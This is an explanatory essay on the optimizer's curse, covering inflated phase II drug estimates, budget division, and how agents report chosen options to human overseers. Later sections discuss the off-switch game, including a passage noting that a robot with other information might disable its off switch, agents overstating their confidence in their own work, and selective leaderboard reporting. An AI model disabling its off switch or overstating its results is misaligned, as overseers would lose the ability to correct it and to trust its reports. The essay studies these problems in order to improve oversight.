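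Drugs often disappoint in phase III. Qu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and adjusting for the selection bias from a proof-of-concept study*, describe anifrolumab, a lupus treatment. In phase II, 62.6% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 40.2% on a placebo, a difference of 22.4 percentage points. In one of two phase III trials, the difference was 18.2 points, and in the other the placebo group did better by 4.2 points. Qu and colleagues saw no clear difference in design or patients that could explain the contrast. A trial sized to detect the phase II difference would have only about two thirds of the patients needed to detect even the 18.2-point difference.

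A phase III trial that is too small also does less to correct the original overestimate. Kulinskaya, Huggins and Dogo (2015), in *Sequential biases in accumulating evidence*, show that when researchers use one trial's result to plan the next, the combined estimate from the two trials is biased. Suppose the true effect is 1, and a first trial of 100 patients is equally likely to estimate it at 1.5 or 0.5. The researchers then run a second trial with 400/V² patients, where V is the first estimate. They recruit 178 patients after the high estimate and 1,600 after the low one. Even if the second trial always estimates the effect correctly at 1, the combined estimate is 1.18 in the first case and 0.97 in the second, which averages 1.08. This average is too high because the second trial is smaller after a high first estimate and so corrects it less.

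An inflated result can also lead a company to spend too much. Erdmann and colleagues cite a warning that a larger estimated effect makes it more tempting to invest heavily and run several trials at once. The company may then pay for more trials of the drug than its true effect justifies, and each trial may be too small.

### Discounting phase II results

Qu and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly recommend the same shrinkage formula as Smith and Winkler. They estimate the prior from the company's earlier trials of similar drugs, including those that failed. When they applied this correction to diabetes and immunology drugs that had been through both a small and a larger trial, the bias in the small trials seemed to diminish. The method needs a record of comparable drugs, which a company may not have for a new type of treatment.

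Erdmann and colleagues asked how much a company should discount a phase II estimate to make the most money. They modelled a cancer drug that came either from a strong group, with an average hazard ratio of 0.69, or from a weak group, with an average of 0.88. Each patient cost $75,000 in phase II and $100,000 in phase III, and each trial also had fixed costs. A successful drug earned more if its measured effect in phase III was larger.

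They compared a naive company with companies that discounted the estimate in two ways:

- The multiplicative method keeps a fixed fraction of the estimate.
- The additive method subtracts a multiple of the standard error, so it discounts small trials more.

Every company also chose the best size for its phase II trial and the best threshold for going ahead to phase III. The table shows the expected profit in three of the 21 cases studied. In the first case, a successful drug earned $100 million, $200 million or $300 million, and in the other two it earned $100 million, $400 million or $500 million.

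| Chance that the drug is from the strong group | Naive | Additive discount | Multiplicative discount | Fraction of the estimate kept by the best multiplicative discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $7.6 million | $7.8 million | $9.9 million | 0.75 |
| 60% | $126.7 million | $133.8 million | $152.3 million | 0.675 |
| 90% | $199.6 million | $212.2 million | $239.4 million | 0.65 |

The multiplicative discount did best in all 21 cases, raising expected profit by 9% to 30%. In the last row of the table, the company that used it went ahead to phase III less often than the naive company (80% of the time instead of 86%) but ran larger trials when it did. Its overall chance of success rose from 70% to 77%.

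Discounting the estimate before deciding whether to go ahead made almost no difference to profit. The company could get the same effect by setting a stricter threshold, as with any decision about whether to act. The naive company had no such adjustment for the size of the phase III trial, which it calculated directly from its raw estimate.

The harm from overestimation is probably smaller than these gains. In the last row, the best discount made the company expect a hazard ratio of 0.76 when the true average was 0.71, so it went well beyond removing the bias. The formula aims for 90% power, and a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake may do better with higher power. The discount was the only way to make the trial larger than the formula's sample size, so some of its benefit would remain even if the phase II estimates were perfect.

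That also helps explain why no single discount suits every drug. The best fraction of the estimate to keep ranged from 0.65 to 0.8, depending on the potential earnings and on how effective the drug was likely to be. Erdmann and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that keeps 0.9, which would have been too small a discount in every case. They stress that their costs and earnings are only illustrative and that each company should do the calculation with its own figures.

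Another remedy is a larger phase II trial, which makes the estimate more accurate. Erdmann and colleagues cite a recommendation that phase II should have at least two thirds as many patients as the ideal phase III trial, but the average in practice is about a quarter. In their model, the best designs had phase II to phase III patient ratios of roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

Companies also use phase II trials to choose between doses, which is another source of inflation. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Utility Score Framework for Dose Optimization Studies with Binary Efficacy-Safety Endpoints*, study trials that compare two doses by a score combining benefits and side effects. The dose with the higher score tends to have had lucky results on everything that raises the score, including the share of patients who responded. It also tends to look too good on related outcomes outside the score, such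 as how long patients go without getting worse. A company that plans its phase III trial from any of these results should allow for this inflation.

### Dividing a fixed budget

An agent may have to divide a fixed amount of a resource among several options. Suppose it has 1,000 hours of computing time for two research projects, and each doubling of the hours on a project adds a benefit equal to that project's true value. The agent then does best by dividing the hours in proportion to the true values.

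The agent estimates the projects' values at 16 and 4, with a prior mean of 10 and k = 0.5. The naive agent gives the projects 800 and 200 hours. The posterior means are 13 and 7, so the corrected agent gives the projects 650 and 350 hours. On average, the naive agent achieves as much as the corrected agent would with 941 hours, so its mistake wastes the equivalent of about 6% of its hours.

The loss is small because the budget is fixed. The naive agent can put too much into one project only by moving hours from another, and the moved hours still do some good. Unlike the investor in the Kelly example, who can borrow, the agent can't increase its total commitment.

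In some cases, the naive division is exactly right:

- If the prior mean is zero and both estimates are positive and equally reliable, the correction multiplies them by the same k, so their proportions stay the same.
- If extra hours on a project never become less useful, both agents give the whole budget to the project with the highest estimate. Only the ranking matters then, and the correction leaves it unchanged.

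Differences in reliability between estimates can also distort how the agent divides its hours. Suppose a speculative project has an estimate of 30 with k = 0.2, and a familiar one has an estimate of 14 with k = 0.8. With the same prior mean of 10, the posterior means are 14 and 13.2. The naive agent gives the speculative project 682 hours when it should get 515. This again wastes about 6% of the budget.

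An agent that overestimates a project can give it too many hours overall and still spend too few of them checking the result. Suppose a few trial runs suggest that a new method improves a program's score by 3 points, but the posterior mean is 1.5. The number of runs needed to confirm an improvement is proportional to 1/(improvement)². An agent that plans for 3 points will therefore set aside only a quarter of the runs needed to confirm a 1.5-point improvement, and may drop a method that works.

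Committing the budget in stages reduces both errors. If the agent divides up 200 hours, updates its estimates and then divides up the remaining 800, the first division affects only a fifth of the budget. This works best when early results are informative. An agent may learn within days whether a computing project is going well, but an investor may have to wait decades to learn whether an asset's expected return is 8% or 16%.

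## Reporting the chosen option's value to human overseers

An agent often reports its estimate to an overseer, who decides what happens next. For example, a manager approves a budget because of an analyst's forecast, or a company adopts a program because of its test scores. The overseer usually sees the chosen option and its estimated value but not the rejected options, so an inflated estimate can lead her to approve a plan she should have stopped.

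### The sceptical executive

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes the opening of Smith and Winkler's paper, in which an executive's analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large positive expected value. The analysis seems fair and unbiased, but she is sceptical. Smith and Winkler suggest that the optimizer's curse may be one cause of such scepticism. An executive who has approved many recommended projects will have experienced what Harrison and March call postdecision surprise many times.

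An executive's distrust of her analysts' estimates is reasonable, but she may discount them by the wrong amount. Suppose m = 0, τ = σ = 1, and she should approve any plan worth more than 1. A plan with a raw estimate of 3 has a posterior mean of 1.5, so she should approve it. But if the analysts have already made this correction and report 1.5, and she halves every figure she receives, she will value the plan at 0.75 and reject it. Analysts should therefore state whether a figure is a raw estimate or a posterior mean, so that the Bayesian correction, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism", is applied only once.

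### Thirty worthless plans

Suppose an agent assesses 30 plans, each worth 0, and its estimates have independent standard normal errors. It reports only the plan with the highest estimate, and the overseer approves any plan with a reported value above 1. The highest estimate averages 2.04 and exceeds 1 in 99.4% of cases, so the overseer almost always approves a worthless plan. If the agent had assessed only one plan, the overseer would have approved it 16% of the time.

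The two reports look alike, since each describes one plan and gives one number. Suppose an overseer has learned, from reports where the agent considered only one plan, that her threshold stops most worthless plans. If the agent then began to search more widely, she would get no warning of the change.

The overseer could bring the approval rate back to 16% by raising her threshold to 2.53 for reports on the best of 30 plans. But this would be too strict if some of the plans were likely to be good. If the plans' true values have mean m = 0 and standard deviation τ = 1, she should approve any plan with an estimate above the shifted threshold t' = 2, however many plans the agent assessed. The best of 30 estimates exceeds 2 in 91% of cases, so if she took the estimate at face value, she would make the wrong decision in at most 9%. The inflated estimate does the most harm when all the plans are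 poor, and a report on the chosen plan alone doesn't show her whether they are.

### What the overseer needs to know

If the plans are independent, an overseer who knows the prior and σ can correct the winning estimate without knowing the number of plans. But her prior may be wrong for the batch she is reviewing. With τ = 1, she would still approve the best of the 30 worthless plans about half the time.

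She can learn about the batch if the agent also discloses how many plans it assessed, and the average and standard deviation of their estimates. Call the standard deviation S. The highest of n normal estimates lies about E × S above their average, where E depends on the number of plans and is 2.04 for thirty. On average, it overstates the plan's true value by

(1 − k) × E × S.

Without k, this gives her only a range for the overestimate. If all the differences between estimates reflect real differences between plans, the overestimate is zero, and if they are all noise, it is E × S. In the example, the estimates average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a reported value of 2.04 is what noise alone would produce on average. The plan might still be good, but its high rank isn't evidence of that.

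To estimate k, she also needs σ. She can then use the variance of the estimates to work out τ², which is about zero in this batch. Thirty estimates don't determine the variance exactly, but she would seldom conclude that k was above one third. Even at one third, she would approve a plan only if its reported value were above 3, and the highest estimate among 30 worthless plans exceeds 3 only 4% of the time. If nobody knows σ, the agent can assess every plan twice. If the errors in the two assessments are independent, the correlation between the two sets of estimates equals k.

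Counting the plans can be difficult. A program may revise one plan many times or drop ideas without scoring them, and thirty slight variations on a plan share most of their errors. A fresh estimate of the winner makes the count unnecessary. Because the agent has already made its choice, a new estimate with an independent error is unbiased, however long the search was. If the overseer used only this estimate, she would again approve worthless plans 16% of the time. Unlike the sample splitting that Berman and colleagues tested, this method takes no data away from the original choice, though the second assessment takes extra work.

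A fresh estimate doesn't help with errors that the agent repeats, such as a misunderstanding of what the overseer wants. Repeated checks by one verifier have the same limitation. To catch these errors, the overseer needs evidence from another source.

### When calibration survives selection

The overseer might rely on the agent's track record instead. An agent is calibrated if the plans it assigns a given value have true values that average to that value. It stays calibrated on the plans it chooses if it chooses by assigned value alone and the other plans' estimates give no further evidence about the chosen plan. Posterior means meet these conditions when the prior is correct and the plans' true values and errors are independent.

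When some estimates are less reliable than others, an agent can pass a simple calibration check and still overvalue the plans it chooses. Suppose the plans' true values have mean m = 0 and standard deviation τ = 1, and the estimation errors have standard deviation σ = 0.5 for half of the plans and σ = 2 for the other half. If the agent multiplies every estimate by 0.32, its average error is zero, and a line fitted to true values against assigned values has a slope of 1, so it seems calibrated. But a plan with a raw estimate of 4 almost always comes from the less reliable half. The agent values such plans at 1.28, when they are worth 0.84 on average. It also undervalues plans with a raw estimate of 1, at 0.32 instead of 0.56. These errors cancel out over all the plans, but the overseer mostly sees the plans with the highest estimates, which the agent overvalues.

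Shared errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose 30 estimates share a common error with a standard deviation of 1, and each also has its own error of the same size. For a plan on its own, k is one third, and an agent that uses this k is calibrated over all its plans. But the common error shifts every estimate in the batch equally, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen. The highest estimate averages 2.89, which the agent corrects to 0.96, while the chosen plan is worth 1.44 on average. The overseer will then reject some plans that she should approve.

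If the plans are instead all equally good, like the drugs in Senn's example, the agent overvalues its choice. With τ = σ = 1 and independent errors, it halves the highest estimate and reports 1.02 on average, though the chosen plan is worth 0 on average. When plans are related, an agent's record on single plans is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it values the plans it chooses. The overseer should check the agent's record on the plans it chose.

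### Deference in the off-switch game

An agent may also have to decide whether to ask for approval at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

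The basic model assumes that the robot cares only about what the human values, that the human knows whether U is positive and decides accordingly, and that waiting costs nothing. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives. If the robot expects the action to be good, its gain from waiting is the average harm that the human would prevent:

E[max(−U, 0)].

Suppose the robot's raw estimate is 2, with m = 0 and τ = σ = 1. A corrected robot believes that U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so it expects to gain 0.025 by waiting. A naive robot that is certain U is 2 expects to gain nothing. One that accounts for its standard error of 1 but doesn't shrink its estimate expects to gain 0.008. If waiting cost 0.01, only the corrected robot would wait.

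Humans also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. In a second version of the model, the human wrongly stops some good actions and allows some bad ones, but makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She stops an action worth U with probability

1/(1 + e^(U/β)),

where a larger β means worse judgment. A robot that is certain its action is good then expects to lose by waiting, because the human can only make things worse. If the robot's belief about U is normal with a positive mean M and standard deviation s, it follows from the model that waiting is worthwhile when β is below s²/(2M).

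This limit is 0.25 both for the corrected robot and for the robot that allows for its standard error but doesn't shrink its estimate, because the correction reduces the mean and the variance in the same proportion when m = 0. If typical actions are harmful, with m = −1, the corrected robot expects a value of only 0.5 and should wait whenever β is below 0.5. The uncorrected robot's limit is still 0.25, so when β is between 0.25 and 0.5 it would act without waiting for a human whose judgment is worth having. In this model, an inflated estimate can weaken the robot's reason to defer, but a robot that is wrongly certain of its estimate has no reason to defer at all.

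The assumption that the human has her own knowledge of U is hard to satisfy. The overseer of the 30 plans knew only what the agent reported. If she approves every report above 1, her approval gives the agent no new evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting can't beat the better of the other two actions when the human's decision doesn't depend on U, so a review improves the decision only if the reviewer has evidence of her own.

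Another assumption concerns the robot's goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists among the premises that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences and that it starts out uncertain about them. A robot with a different objective might gain nothing from human correction, however uncertain it was. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information, but its robot also aims to maximize the human's utility.

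Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, the human is the robot's only source of further information. If it had other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn more about the action, and decide for itself. Making the robot as uncertain as possible isn't a solution, because it would choose badly among the actions it could propose. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior distribution, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

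### Publishing the best of many language models

Leaderboards report the value of a chosen option to the public. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Readers of the leaderboard saw the published score but not how many versions the company had tested.

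To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was within the expected noise. This is correct, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to select one that is too high. The intervals extended about 21 points either side of each score. If they were 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score more than 20 points too high on average.

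Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of testing many versions, but they report it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation combined two effects. A company that tests many versions may find one that is better, which is a legitimate use of a benchmark, or one that was only lucky. In Arena's own simulation, which used identical versions, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

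Arena's distinction is sound, and the test with identical copies is the better evidence because the copies have no real differences. The effect could be larger than 11 points for models with fewer votes, since their scores are noisier. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

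Even a modest overestimate can change which company seems to have the better model. If one company publishes the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions and another submits a slightly better model once, the first company's model may rank higher. This could mislead a customer choosing between them.

Fresh votes reduce the overestimate because they arrive after the company has made its choice. Arena said that if more than 10 models had been in private testing at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Under a similar rule in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a score based on votes from before a model's release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes eventually correct the score, but people may already have acted on the first score.

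### Programs that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies programs that make many such choices in a row. In each round, a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, scores them on the same small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that were not used for selection.

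The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the other questions when the selection set had 16 questions, but only 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Most changes proposed after the first rewrite were harmful, so a program that judged them on a few questions had many chances to mistake a bad change for a good one.

This is unusually direct evidence of selection, because Hu and Tang compared the overestimates with a prediction. They used the formula above, (1 − k) × E × S, and added a term for the error that all four versions share because the program compares them with the same current instructions. They also accounted for the program keeping only changes that looked like improvements. For changes kept in the first round, the predicted overestimate was 9.0 points with 16 questions, and the observed one was 9.1. With 64 questions, the prediction was 3.8 and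 the observed overestimate was 3.2. The predictions were close only on average, and in individual settings they were sometimes wrong by several points.

Once a program had replaced its instructions, the measured gains from later changes were too high by less than the formula predicted. With 16 questions, the excess was 5.2 points instead of 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest that the current instructions already had an inflated score, so a new version needed an even higher score to replace them. This may have blocked some real improvements as well as some bad changes, but we can't tell from the experiment.

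Scoring the first and the latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still wrong by about 6 points. Hu and Tang tested stricter decision rules, including one that used posterior means and another that confirmed the winner on separate questions. Over whole runs, neither did better than keeping whatever scored higher. The inflated score was therefore a clearer problem for people reading the program's log than for the program's choices.

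### Validation and test scores of research agents

Some AI agents do machine-learning research in which they train many models, compare them on validation data, and choose one to submit. Human evaluators then score the submitted model on unseen test data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that an agent that keeps adjusting its models to the same validation data could, in principle, report a result far better than the submitted model's true performance. The paper examines why this gap is usually small.

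*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents competed in past contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Choosing each agent's final model by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. This increase measures regret but probably overstates it, because the model with the best test score may also have been lucky on the test data.

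Earlier agents of this kind did worse if they searched for too long, and researchers blamed overfitting, meaning that the models fit the validation data too closely. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing two ways of scoring models. In the first, the agent split the data itself and reported its own scores. Its average result was at the 57th percentile of Kaggle competitors after 24 hours and slightly lower after 72 hours. In the second, a separate system scored all the models on the same hidden data and used another hidden set to choose the final one. The average result was at the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

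Under the second method, choosing the final model on the data that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on new data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the data, caused the earlier decline. Some models had lucky splits, and some had bugs that produced perfect validation scores.

The lucky splits are an ordinary case of the optimizer's curse. The bugs are more like the studies with occasional blunders, where the highest estimate is the least reliable. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the second method changed how the data were split, who calculated the scores and how the final choice was made. The experiment also compared final results, so it didn't measure how much the reported scores overstated them. But it suggests that noisy scores can harm the search itself, since the agent builds new models from the ones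 that seemed best.

### Agents' confidence in their own work

An overseer may ask an agent how likely its work is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for such estimates before, during and after tasks. The estimates were too high at every stage, and some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time.

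Selection among finished solutions can't explain all of this, because the agents were already overconfident before they had produced any. They may have been judging the most promising approach they could think of, in which case selection still contributed. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from a general tendency to be overconfident. A further experiment could do so by having an agent rate all its candidate solutions, including those it rejects, and then testing them all. If the ratings were right on average but too high for the chosen solutions, selection would be the cause. If they were too high for chosen and rejected solutions alike, correcting for selection would leave much of the overconfidence in place.

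The agents' estimates were best calibrated when the request asked them to look for bugs. Estimates made before a task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though the difference wasn't always significant.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that results pooled over many tasks can mix real foresight with differences in task difficulty. An agent could do well on such a test by being confident about easy tasks and doubtful about hard ones, even if it couldn't tell a good solution from a bad one on the same task. An overseer judging one proposed solution needs the agent to be able to make that distinction.

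Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from a model's internal activity as it worked on programming and database tasks, instead of asking the model. In tests with three fairly small language models, this was more accurate than methods based on the model's output. An overseer could use such a prediction as a separate check on the agent's own claims. But if a developer used it to pick the best of many attempts, the prediction for the chosen attempt could be inflated too. The overseer would then need another check that wasn't used to make the choice.
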